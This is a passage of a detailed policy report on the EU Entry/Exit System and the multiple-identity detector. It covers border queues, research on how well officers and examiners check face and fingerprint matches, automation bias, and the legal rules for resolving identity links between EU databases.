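A similar mistake can happen without a twin. On 28 March 2026, officers at Faro in Portugal told Michelle O'Gorman, another British traveller, that she had overstayed and would face a ban. She counted 61 days in the Schengen area and had the passport stamps to prove it, but she says the officers refused to listen. The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to entry exit system glitch* (2026) reports the incident based only on her account.

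By her account, nobody opened the passport at the right pages. If she is right, the officers broke a rule. For the first 180 days of the EES, guards had to check the passport stamps as well as the electronic record when they counted earlier stays, because lawmakers had foreseen gaps in the new records. On 28 March that period still had about two weeks to run.

In both cases, the officers had evidence at hand that contradicted the result on the screen. They could have understood it without forensic skill or a difficult comparison of fingerprints or faces.

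### Queues and missing records

The Cluj stop lasted about 15 minutes, long enough for an officer to register about 13 new travellers at Krone's average of 70 seconds each. A guard who takes a disputed match seriously therefore holds up many people whom she can see waiting.

Border queues grew in 2026. Olivier Jankovec, who heads ACI Europe, estimated that border processing took up to 70% longer with the EES, according to heise online's *Smart Borders under pressure*. ACI Europe wants looser rules, so its estimate may be too high. Euro Prospects' *Inside the EU's New Border System That Answers to No One* cites July data from the Financial Times and Qsensor showing that average waits rose over a year from 60 to 120 minutes in Frankfurt and from 31 to 60 minutes in Munich. DW's *EU border check system causes summer travel chaos* (2026) reported waits of up to five hours at peak times.

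None of these figures measures how long officers spend on a match. When queues are long, officers probably hurry and skip the optional steps first, such as the fingerprint check after a face match or the phone call to a SIRENE bureau, though a long queue could also mean that they are checking carefully. The Borders Code lets guards send a traveller to a second-line check, away from the main desks, so that one disputed match doesn't stop the lane. This works only if someone is free to staff the second line, and PAX News reports that staff shortages and inadequate border infrastructure may be causing some of the delays.

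Countries have shortened the queues by suspending biometric collection. Guards can still run the passport search, and for the twin at Cluj, a careful passport search would have been better than the face check. But a passport search can't reveal that one person is travelling on two passports, and detecting this is the main reason for having a biometric system.

Switching the whole system off does more damage, because nobody records the crossing. If the EES has an entry but no exit for a traveller, it automatically flags them as an overstayer once their permitted time runs out. Checks go faster at the airport that switched the system off, but an officer somewhere else has to sort out the flag weeks later, possibly while also dealing with a queue.

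The law partly covers equipment failures. Staff must store the data locally and enter them in the EES once it works again, or stamp the passport if even local storage fails. The EES then marks the record as coming from a fallback procedure, so the next guard should know to treat it with caution. Officers in Lisbon and Gran Canaria went back to stamping passports after repeated crashes, according to Emerging Europe. But if nobody later enters the traveller's exit, the EES has no exit record to mark.

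The rollout also caused gaps of this kind. A Commission official told a parliamentary committee that countries had to register only 35% of crossings in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Civil Liberties concerned about technical problems*. A visitor could enter at a desk that was using the EES and leave through one that wasn't, without anyone breaking a rule.

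Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update* lists nine countries that may continue to suspend checks even though the rule allowing it has expired: Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland. If they do, officers across the Schengen area will keep finding incomplete records, even in countries that register everyone.

### The Commission's account

The Commission presents the EES as a help to border staff. Its *More secure, efficient and convenient way* (2026) lists faster checks, more efficient work, better security and less irregular migration among the benefits. Emerging Europe reported that one of Commissioner Brunner's spokesmen called the rollout "smooth and well-managed". By July, von der Leyen had conceded that much work remained on the technical issues, according to Eunews (2026). Euronews' *EU warnt* (2026) reports that an EU official had already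 warned that stabilising the system could take up to two years.

Checks may still become faster, as claimed. First registrations take the longest, and as more regular visitors have a file, a larger share of travellers will need only a 1:1 check. That would give officers more time for difficult matches, unless airports respond to the time saved by cutting staff.

As evidence of a security benefit, the Commission mostly cites refusals of entry. Wahl's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* reports the Commission's figures of 30 March 2026, which were more than 45 million crossings and over 24,000 refusals. By 21 April the totals had reached over 56 million crossings and 28,500 refusals, 700 of them on security grounds, according to CILT(UK)'s *Chaos for travellers with new EU entry-exit system* (2026). That is about 50 refusals per 100,000 crossings, with only about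 2.5% of refusals made on security grounds.

The Commission's totals are weak evidence about biometric matching, because guards refuse people who lack a visa or enough money for the trip, and they did so when the only record was a passport stamp. The totals don't show whether a biometric match led to a refusal or whether the match was correct, and both would have to be true to credit the EES with that refusal.

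The figure for overstayers has a similar weakness. The system had flagged more than 4,000 people as overstayers before April, according to The Connexion's *EU Entry-Exit System flags 4,000 Schengen overstayers*, but this was during the phased rollout, when missing exit records were to be expected. Many of the 4,000 probably did overstay, but some may have been in O'Gorman's position.

The Commission's best example is a single case, also from Romania. Biometric checks there showed one person using two identities with separate documents, according to The Brussels Times.

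An officer who looks only at the face may not be able to tell that case, in which one person had two identities, from the one at Cluj, in which two people looked alike. Fingerprints would usually show which it is, as long as someone took them at the earlier crossing.

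## How well people check what a matching system tells them

The officers at Cluj-Napoca could hardly have told the twins apart by their faces. Most false matches involve people who look less alike, so an attentive officer ought to catch many of them. Psychologists have found that people are poor at catching false matches between faces. The results are much better for fingerprints, at least when trained examiners compare them.

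### Passport officers and unfamiliar faces

People recognise friends easily, even in a bad photograph, so they tend to overestimate how well they can compare two pictures of a stranger. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office during a normal working day. Students came to the officers' desks, and a screen showed a photograph of either the student or a similar-looking student of the same sex. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether it showed the person at the desk. Officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of those of someone else.

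Passport control is harder than this test in at least two ways. The genuine photographs in the test were only a few days old, and the researchers picked each lookalike from just 17 students, whereas an impostor can search for a much closer likeness.

The passport officers had more than eight years' experience in the job on average, and nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. Neither the experience nor the training seems to have helped much. Length of service did not predict accuracy, and the officers scored 79% on a standard test with 40 pairs of faces, about the same as the general population (81%).

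Two years later, the researchers compared 27 officers with 38 students, using new photographs of the same people alongside older ones. Both groups did about equally well overall. They recognised only 71% of the genuine pairs but rejected 89% of the false ones, so the older photographs mainly made them miss genuine matches.

White and colleagues suspect that officers don't improve with experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. The same is probably true at the border. A guard who wrongly confirms a match to an entry ban sends the traveller home and may never hear about the mistake.

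### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Search software makes the reviewer's task harder because it picks out the people in a database who look most like the person being searched for. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated a task that Australian passport staff do about 60 times a day. Participants saw a real passport photograph and eight candidates that the software had chosen from more than a million images. They had 18 seconds to pick out the same person or decide that none of the candidates matched. Half of the lists contained the right person.

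The 24 ordinary review staff answered correctly for 48.1% of the lists, and 48 untrained people for 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day comparing faces in suspected fraud cases, reached 69.1%.

A participant who always answered "not there" without looking at the pictures would have scored 50%. The review staff scored slightly lower because they too often picked a stranger. The specialists picked fewer wrong people, although they overlooked the right one about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks matters more to someone who might be wrongly linked to another person's record.

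Children's faces were even harder to match. In a separate experiment, students were 45% accurate for adults in their forties and 39% accurate for children aged 6 to 13, even though the children's earlier photographs were more recent than the adults'. Border guards can use only the face when they check a child under 12 in the EES.

The study is most relevant to a detective who searches the EES by face alone and may get 400 candidates instead of eight. Border searches always include fingerprints, which changes the kind of non-matching people the software returns.

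### How a machine's verdict shifts judgement

The candidate lists did not show whether any of the eight pictures was a match. A border guard, however, is usually told whether the system found a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how this kind of information affects people's judgments. In the study, 376 volunteers in Maryland were given 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half.

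| Label on the pair | Different people judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

One explanation would be that people look less carefully once they have an answer. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "same". With H for the share of genuine pairs a person accepts and F for the share of false pairs, the two measures are:

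sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If the label had distracted people from the faces, d′ would have dropped. It was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" label, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion, however, fell from 0.27 to 0.05. It works much like the threshold t in the software, so a "same" label in effect lowers the viewer's threshold. The volunteers apparently looked just as hard with either label, so telling officers to look harder may not help much.

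Labels from a human shifted volunteers' judgements as much as labels from a computer did, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people (18%) than computers (8%). This is a problem for any procedure in which a second officer sees the first officer's decision.

The system's answer also seems to influence people more when the images are worse. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. Poor lighting or a turned head could have a similar effect, and the matching service accepts such pictures with a warning.

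### Would people do better to obey the software?

When people overrule a matching system, the system is often right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 adults judged whether 78 pairs of faces matched, with each pair shown for two, five or ten seconds. They then saw a simulated system's answer, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have scored much higher by always agreeing with the system, but they overruled it on some pairs where it was right.

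On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its verdict made people less accurate. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, describe the same pattern in their earlier work, where people with a good system did worse than the system alone. This does not justify having border guards accept every match the software reports, because these experiments count accuracy over all pairs, and half of the pairs usually show the same person. A border guard reviews only the cases that the software has already called a match. In the example of 100,000 EES searches, a guard who always agreed with the software would be wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.

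People tend to miss false matches when they are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25% of false pairs when half of all pairs were false, and nearly 50% when only one in ten was. A reviewer in an asylum office where only 2% of candidates are false may therefore catch a smaller share of the false matches than an equally able airport officer who sees them more often.

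Mueller and colleagues made false pairs rare in their experiments too. They told participants in London that about 10% of 160 pairs would show different people, and used a real face recognition system that got every pair right. One group of 54 people saw the system's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the people who saw only the verdict became more willing to say "match". They also grew just as confident about pairs with doubtful scores as about pairs with clear ones.

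This is a reason to show officers the score, but not yet a strong one. The system in the experiment never made a mistake, so the results can't show whether seeing the score helps anyone catch a false match.

The effect of queues is also not entirely clear. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the faces for only two seconds made more errors without the system's help and changed their answers to agree with it more often. They did not accept significantly more of its mistakes, but it made only two at each speed, too few to show whether time pressure has that effect.

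### Fingerprint examiners

Trained fingerprint examiners make far fewer false identifications. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave on surfaces, and a print taken from a known person. The researchers chose pairs comparable to what a search of 58 million people would return, so prints from different people were not obviously different.

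*False positives rare from fingerprint examiners* (2011) reports that fingerprint examiners made only six false identifications, an error rate of about 0.1%. They were much more likely to make the opposite mistake, wrongly excluding about 7.5% of the genuine pairs. Other participants who independently examined the same pairs caught all six false identifications.

*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), a study by the Miami-Dade police, tested 109 fingerprint examiners. They had a false identification rate of 3.0% and missed 7.5% of genuine matches, according to *Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. After an independent examiner verified the decisions, the rates fell to 0% and 3%, according to Identity Week's *US study finds remarkably accurate latent fingerprinting*. The study included only 532 verified decisions, so the true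 rate of false identifications after verification may be low but not zero.

Neither 0.1% nor 3.0% should be treated as a constant, since they differ thirtyfold. The choice of prints may explain part of the gap. For palm prints, which SIS also stores, *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* gives a rate of 0.7% from a test of 226 examiners.

Examiners are not perfectly consistent either. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that 72 examiners, retested after about seven months, repeated 89.1% of their identifications. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", so the examiners had usually become less sure rather than reversed their decisions. An officer with a traveller at the desk needs an option like "inconclusive", and the closest equivalent is referral to a second-line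 check.

The order of candidates on the screen can also mislead experts. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012) added 3,680 candidate lists to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the matching print appeared. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes when the correct print was further down. They had presumably learned that the software usually puts the correct print first. A police search that shows the best 200 faces first could encourage the same habit. Shuffling the candidates would weaken it, but would also slow the search when the top candidate is correct.

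Border fingerprints should be easier to compare than crime-scene marks because the traveller places four fingers on a scanner. But most border guards are not fingerprint examiners, unlike the experts who check Eurodac matches.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If a system's verdict lowers people's threshold, asking for their own judgement first might protect them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Their 150 participants in Spain read witness statements and judged whether a defendant was guilty. They were also shown an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that contradicted the evidence in the last of three cases. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

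The advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the machine's wrong opinion and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had similar results.

Few participants adopted the wrong opinion, though. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 chose the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The machine mostly made people unsure, which matters less at a border if an unsure officer can ask for help, and more if the screen offers only "confirm" and "reject".

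Agudo and colleagues cite other experiments in which the benefit of judging first lasted. In one, on choosing healthier meals, people who judged first did better when the AI's answer was wrong and followed it less often. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Judging first therefore probably helps, but authorities should not count on it unless they also preserve the first answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest sending disagreements between the human and the machine to a third party.

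In a 1:N search, an officer cannot easily judge a match before learning the software's result, because the officer sees only records the software has picked. A back office could avoid this problem by giving an examiner a mix of image pairs that the software had and had not matched, without saying which are which. A 1:1 check is simpler because the officer can compare the traveller with the stored photograph before the screen shows the result.

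### Choosing and training reviewers

Individual accuracy varies widely around these averages. On one test, where guessing would score 50%, some of the Sydney passport officers scored 100% and others scored below 70%. Studies that retest the same people find that these differences are stable. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by their results on a face-matching test, which costs little and works immediately. Mueller and colleagues also found that people who were better at matching faces without the system made better use of its advice.

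Training has a weaker record. The Sydney officers were taught to compare faces feature by feature but did no better than students. Telling trainees after each attempt whether they were right has produced modest gains. The specialist examiners in the candidate-list study had more training, but they also worked alongside other experts and may have stayed in the job because they were good at it. There were only seven of them, too few to separate these causes.

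A border force could test how well all its officers check matches and assign the best to the second line, where disputed matches should go. Not every officer would need to be exceptional, and this would meet the AI Act's requirement for competent overseers better than a certificate from a short course would.

### What one and two reviewers would catch

The 100,000 EES searches in the earlier example produced about 100 false candidates and 49 true ones. If one officer reviewed them all and made errors at the rates White and colleagues measured in Sydney, she would accept 14% of the false candidates and reject 6% of the true ones, confirming about 14 false matches and 46 true ones. Her review would reduce the share of wrong matches among those that led to action from two-thirds to about 23%. That is a large improvement, but 23% is still far too high if each match leads to a refusal of entry.

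The 14 false matches fall to about two if two officers must both confirm each match and they make mistakes independently. The AI Act requires this double confirmation for some remote identifications.

The second officer may also copy the first in a share b of cases and judge independently in the rest. With q for the share of false candidates that each would accept alone:

share of false candidates both accept = b × q + (1 − b) × q²

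With b at one half, about eight false matches get through.

Even two officers who never see each other's answers are unlikely to reduce the false confirmations to two, because some pairs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 20 of the 100 false candidates look so similar to the traveller that each officer accepts half of them, and that each accepts 5% of the other 80. One officer still confirms 14 on average, but two working independently would both confirm about five, nearly all of them from the difficult group.

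| Who checks | False candidates confirmed, of 100 | True candidates confirmed, of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 49 |
| One officer | 14 | 46 |
| Two officers, errors independent | 2 | 43 |
| Two officers, with 20 difficult candidates | 5 | 43 |
| Second officer copies the first half the time | 8 | 45 |
| Second officer always copies the first | 14 | 46 |
| One fingerprint examiner | 0.1 to 3 | 45 |

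The share b is an assumption, and measured effects suggest that knowing a colleague's answer does less harm than copying it. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a "same" label raised false acceptances by about a third, from 19% to 25%. If the second officer's rate also rose by a third, from 14% to about 18%, she would let through two or three false matches instead of two. A bigger danger is that she doesn't compare the images because she is busy and trusts her colleague.

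Howard and colleagues cite experiments by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people who compared faces together did better than individuals. But the pairs either did no better than their stronger member or did worse than would be expected if their errors were independent.

The last row of the table uses the examiner error rates from the two fingerprint studies. A single examiner would let through fewer false matches than two officers in most of these cases, and would confirm about as many true ones. If a match was made by fingerprint, an authority that can afford one more reviewer should probably send the prints to an examiner instead of asking a second officer to look at the face.

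### From the laboratory to the border booth

The 14% could be much too high or much too low, depending on how the software found the candidate. A false fingerprint match links the traveller to someone with similar ridges, but there is no reason to expect their faces to be similar. The other person may be of a different sex or twice the age, so an officer who looks at the photograph should reject most such matches at once. If the software searched by face, the false candidates will be lookalikes chosen from millions of records, so an officer may do worse than the staff in Sydney, who were tested on lookalikes from a small group of students.

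Unlike the participants, officers can also read the name and passport number, ask questions and take fingerprints again. At Cluj that evidence was enough to resolve the case. Experiments that use only faces cannot measure how often officers use it.

In other respects, conditions are worse in a border booth than in a laboratory, where sessions are short, the photographs are usually good and nobody is waiting. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite studies in which people became considerably worse during a single long session at noticing that two faces belonged to different people. *Face matching in a long task* states in its full title that "enforced rest and desk-switching cannot maintain identification accuracy".

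The same answer also has different consequences in the two settings. The Sydney officers were looking for impostors, so "same person" was the lenient answer, but when a border guard checks a match to an entry ban, that answer counts against the traveller. Guards may give it more readily than the experiments suggest if they fear letting a wanted person through, or less readily if they dislike accusing travellers. Nobody has published the rate for EU border guards, and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that even the number of impostors at borders is unknown.

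The comparisons between groups and procedures should therefore transfer better than the exact percentages, which will be different at every border post.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued from evidence of this kind that people are generally unable to do the checking that the policies assign to them. In his view, the policies then do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can introduce doubtful software on the grounds that a human will check it, and can blame that human when something goes wrong.

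Something similar happened after Cluj, where the police blamed only their officers, although the trouble began with a faulty record in the system.

Officials in Catalonia's prisons use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, the officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk do reoffend. The officials may be accepting some ratings without checking them, but the 3.2% doesn't show how many bad ratings they caught, because it covers all ratings, including low-risk ones that may be mostly right.

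Green's first claim is too strong for biometric matching. A border guard can check a match by comparing two images and a passport, while a prison official has nothing to check a prediction about the future against. At the Sydney error rate, one officer would stop 86 of 100 false matches, and a fingerprint examiner would stop nearly all. Removing these people because they make mistakes would leave the travellers worse off, unless the authority also stopped acting on the matches.

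Green's second claim is harder to dismiss, because the EES rules limit the software's errors but not those of the officers who review its matches. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and would let the public examine both before the system starts. The sBMS started without published evidence that its oversight works.

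Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see a similar danger in the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that an officer attended a course on automation bias and has a button to reject a match, but not that she catches false matches. Langer et al. would also test whether overseers detect and correct wrong outputs, though they concede that such tests are expensive and that results from one workplace may not hold in another. The expense is easier to justify for border authorities than for most, since the same few tasks recur at some 1,500 crossing points.

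## Deciding whether two records belong to one person

A border guard who checks a match decides about one journey. With the multiple-identity detector (MID), officials will also decide whether records in different databases belong to one person. The MID will store each decision as a coloured link for as long as two or more databases hold the linked data, and later users may rely on it.

The MID is not operating yet and has no firm start date, so nobody has tested this procedure in ordinary work.

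### What starts a comparison

The procedure comes from Chapter V, *Multiple-identity detector*, of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2019/817* (2019), the interoperability law for borders and visas. The EU has amended the regulation since 2019, and the current consolidated version dates from 28 January 2025. In the 2019 wording, four events start a comparison:

- a border authority creates or updates a traveller's EES file;
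- a consulate creates or updates a visa application in VIS;
- someone applies for an ETIAS travel authorisation, or the file changes;
- an authority enters or updates a SIS alert for an entry ban or an order to leave.

The sBMS then compares any new fingerprints or facial images with the templates it already holds. The search portal looks for the same or similar names, birth dates and nationalities, and for the same travel document. If nothing matches, the border check or application continues as usual. If there is a match, the MID links the records and gives the link a colour.

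The MID compares records only across databases, so two EES files for one man will not by themselves produce a link, even if he registered under two names. It would not have produced a link at Cluj-Napoca either, if it had been running and the twins had records only in the EES.

### White or yellow

The software can create only white and yellow links. Green and red links require an official's decision, as does replacing a yellow link with a white one.

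| Fingerprints or face | Name, birth date, sex, nationality | Travel document | Colour from the software | Colours open to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Same or similar | Any | White | No review |
| Match | Different | Any | Yellow | White: one person, justified. Red: one person, unjustified |
| Do not match | Same | Different or none | Yellow | Green: two people. Red: two people, unjustified |
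| Do not match | Same, similar or different | Same | Yellow | Green: two people. Red: two people, at least one misusing the document |
| Missing from at least one database | Same or similar | Same | White | No review |
| Missing from at least one database | Different | Same | Yellow | Green: two people. Red: one person, unjustified |

The rules for the two automatic link colours, yellow and white, overlap when the biometrics match. Article 30 makes the link yellow if the identity data are "similar or different", while Article 33 makes it white if they are "the same or similar". A record with one misspelt name fits both. Article 28 settles the conflict by making the link white if the data are the same or similar, and yellow if they cannot be considered similar. The misspelt record therefore gets a white link that no official has checked.

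But Article 28, read alone, would also create a white link between two strangers who share a name and birth date but have different fingerprints. Article 30 lists that combination as yellow, and Article 33 does not list it as white. The sensible reading is that Article 28 creates a white link only where Article 33 allows one. The regulation doesn't state this, so eu-LISA has to build it into the software.

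### How alike two names must be

The European Commission had to define "same" and "similar". The European Parliament rejected its first attempt in January 2022 by 353 votes to 336, according to Agence Europe. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/333* (2023) sets out the rules now in force.

Two sets of identity data are the same if they have the same birth date and sex, and at least one surname, one first name and one nationality are identical. The names can include former names, birth names and aliases.

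The Commission wrote an exhaustive list of the differences that data can have and still count as similar. Besides transliterations and reversed fields, it includes a single added, missing or changed character, two swapped letters, a truncated name, a birth date converted from another calendar, and a country or city that has changed its name. No difference in sex is allowed.

These rules will spare many travellers a needless interview over a typing error. They are also loose enough to count two birth dates as similar when one changed digit turns 1988 into 1998. This is mostly harmless when the biometrics match, because a false fingerprint match is unlikely to involve a stranger with nearly the same name and birth date. Relatives, especially twins, are more of a problem.

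Aliases create a different risk. A SIS alert can include a "misused identity", the name of a real person whom the subject of the alert has impersonated. If the victim applies for ETIAS with a passport that also appears in the alert, the names and passport will match. Because ETIAS holds no biometrics, Article 33 then appears to prescribe an automatic white link between the victim and the impostor's alert. Fingerprints would distinguish the two people, but the procedure does not require any.

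The rules did not cover Eurodac until 2026. The EDPS (2025) noticed that the Commission's draft amendment added Eurodac to the comparison tables but not to the definition of identity data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/327* (2026) corrected the omission. The similarity rules may be hardest to apply to Eurodac records, because asylum seekers often arrive without documents and officials may write their names as they hear them.

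eu-LISA must monitor how its algorithm applies the list and report to a Commission expert group. If officials would have to turn too many yellow links white, the Commission must request an adjustment "prioritising the yellow links created between identity data that are considered more similar". This could mean sorting the queue so that officials see the probably harmless links first, or it could mean making those links white automatically. Only the first preserves the human check.

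eu-LISA must follow the list when making the adjustment, so it cannot add a new kind of similarity. However, some entries still leave it discretion. For example, the list sets no minimum length for a truncated name, so "Al" might count as a short form of "Alexandra".

Reducing the number of yellow links could help officers catch fraud, because an officer who sees hundreds of harmless links may miss the rare fraudulent one. In face-matching experiments, people likewise missed more false pairs when such pairs were rare. The rules oblige the Commission to act when there are too many harmless yellow links, but they impose no equivalent duty for wrong white links. Few of those would come to light anyway, because no official reviews white links when the software creates them.

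### A marriage, a namesake and a pair of twins

Elira Krasniqi, an invented traveller, visited Germany on a visa before the EES started, so VIS holds her fingerprints and surname. She then married, took the surname Berisha and got a new passport. Her country has since gained visa-free travel, and on her next trip a border guard creates an EES file for her. Her fingerprints match those in VIS but her surname doesn't, so the two records get a yellow link. The guard has to let her explain. A marriage certificate or her old passport should be enough to turn the link white.

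If she still needed a visa and already had an EES file as Krasniqi, the same marriage might not produce a yellow link. Her new visa application would include her surname at birth. The rules appear to allow a comparison between any two surname fields, so the MID would find "Krasniqi" in both records and, if the biometrics also matched, create a white link. It could not do this in the first case because the EES has no field for former names. Women are likely to face most of these yellow links, since they change their surname at marriage more often than men.

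Suppose two Egyptians called Ahmed Hassan have the same recorded birth date. Such matches are more likely because authorities often enter 1 January for people who don't know their date of birth. One man has an entry ban in SIS with fingerprints, and the other applies for a visa. Their names match but their fingerprints don't, so the link is yellow. The consulate compares the prints and changes the link to green. When a later search brings up both records, an official with access to both databases will see that they belong to different people. The MID is most useful in cases like this, because without it the second man may have to clear up the same confusion on every trip.

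The result is less certain if the alert contains no biometrics and the men have different passports. Articles 30 to 33 do not assign a link colour to that combination. Article 28, read alone, would again produce a white link, which would attach the ban to the wrong man.

Marta and Julia are identical twins. Marta has a SIS alert with a photograph but no fingerprints, and Julia's EES file contains a facial image. The European Parliament and Council define biometric data as fingerprints, facial images or both, which does not rule out a link based on the face alone. The sisters share a surname, birth date and nationality but have different first names, so the link is yellow. A border guard correctly concludes that they are two people, but she cannot make the link green. Article 31 allows green only if the biometrics differ, or if they are missing from a database and both records contain the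 same travel document. A white or red link would mean that the sisters are one person, white if there is a good explanation for the different names and red if there is not.

If the sisters were named Marian and Marina, the MID would automatically create a white link, with no guard checking it, because the names differ only by two swapped letters. An official with access to both databases who searched for Marina would then also receive her sister's alert.

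The missing green link affects many more people than twins, because the colour scheme works only if the software is always right about the biometrics. An ordinary false fingerprint match between strangers produces the same combination of a reported biometric match and different names, and an official who catches the error has no colour with which to record it. Likewise, if worn fingertips make the software miss a match between two records of one woman under the same name, an official who recognises the mistake can't choose white, because Article 33 requires matching biometrics.

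A practical solution would be to read "share the same biometric data" as the official's finding, not the software's. A guard who rejects a false match could then treat the biometrics as different. If the records belong to strangers with different names and passports, no reason for a link would remain, and someone would have to delete it. However, Chapter V provides for erasing incorrect green, red and white links but does not mention yellow ones.

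The Commission's technical rules or the planned software for resolving links, the Central Solution for Link Resolution, may offer a "false match" option. If neither does, some officials will probably leave the link yellow and others will choose the colour that seems closest, so people in the same position will get different results.

### Who resolves a yellow link

Who has to check the link usually depends on which record triggered the comparison. For certain SIS alerts, the SIRENE bureau that handles the alert checks the link instead.

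| What set off the link | Who resolves it | Duty in Chapter V to hear the person | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EES file | The EES authority, usually a border guard | Yes | Without delay; at the border, within 12 hours "where possible" |
| Visa application | Visa authority | No | Without delay |
| ETIAS application | ETIAS Central Unit or a national ETIAS unit | No | Without delay |
| SIS entry ban or order to leave | SIRENE bureau of the country entering the alert | No | Without delay |
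| Any of these, if the link leads to a SIS alert for an arrest, a missing or vulnerable person, a judicial procedure or a police check | SIRENE bureau of the country that created the alert | No | Without delay |

The parallel regulation for police, asylum and criminal records has its own list. The new Eurodac law added an entry to it from 12 June 2026, according to EurLexa.

The official must assess each link separately but take earlier links into account. This is reasonable when the earlier link is right, but if it is wrong, the next official starts from a colleague's mistake. Howard and colleagues found that labels from a human shift judgement as much as labels from a computer do.

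The European Commission says that the MID includes safeguards against discrimination for people with several lawful identities. For someone like Elira, the most important is the duty to start the check in her presence, offer her the chance to explain and take her explanation into account. But this duty applies only to the EES authority, so it covers a border guard with a queue but not a consulate. A consulate normally has days to resolve a link, yet it may do so without asking the applicant anything.

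Officials are justified in not contacting the subjects of some SIS alerts, because police can't watch someone discreetly if an official has already asked that person about the alert. This reason does not apply to most visa and ETIAS applicants, whom an official could ask in writing about a second surname. Other laws may let officials request further information, but Chapter V does not require them to do so before they choose a link's colour.

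The official may also need an answer from a colleague abroad. In the Council of the EU's *Non-paper on the Implementation of Interoperability* (2025), a compilation of comments from governments, Slovakia explained that SIRENE officers and visa officers use separate channels to contact their counterparts. It argued that resolving links will remain unnecessarily complex without a common channel. Sweden considered a common channel useful but not urgent, and wanted a legal analysis before officials exchange personal information in free text.

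### Twelve hours, where possible

At the border, the check should take place "where possible" within 12 hours after the MID creates the yellow link, so the limit is more a target than a deadline. Chapter V does not set out what happens to the traveller if the check is late, or what counts as a good reason for the delay.

A more basic problem is that the link may not exist while the traveller is still at the desk. The MID starts when personal data reach the central EES. Sweden and Norway reported that EES experts understood this to happen only after the guard has decided to admit or refuse the traveller, who could have left by then. Sweden pointed out that resolving the link would then serve "for file maintenance only", and that the 12-hour limit would have lost its purpose.

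Several governments want a "pre-launch", in which the MID would begin its search before the decision. Belgium proposed this in a July note, the Council of the EU's *Implementation of Interoperability* (2025), to shorten the traveller's time at the booth. eu-LISA had already presented a technical solution. Norway disliked the term because it implied a workaround without a legal basis.

Sweden argued that no workaround is necessary. The EES keeps a traveller's individual file separate from the record of each entry, so a guard can create the file first, let the MID run, and record the entry or refusal afterwards. The wording of Article 27 supports Sweden, since creating or updating the individual file starts the comparison. However, the EES rules provide for a guard, when deciding on entry, to confirm data entered at a kiosk. Sweden replied that the guard has to verify the traveller's identity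 before that decision anyway. Belgium's proposals were still on a working party's agenda in April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Non-paper on the Implementation of Interoperability* (2026).

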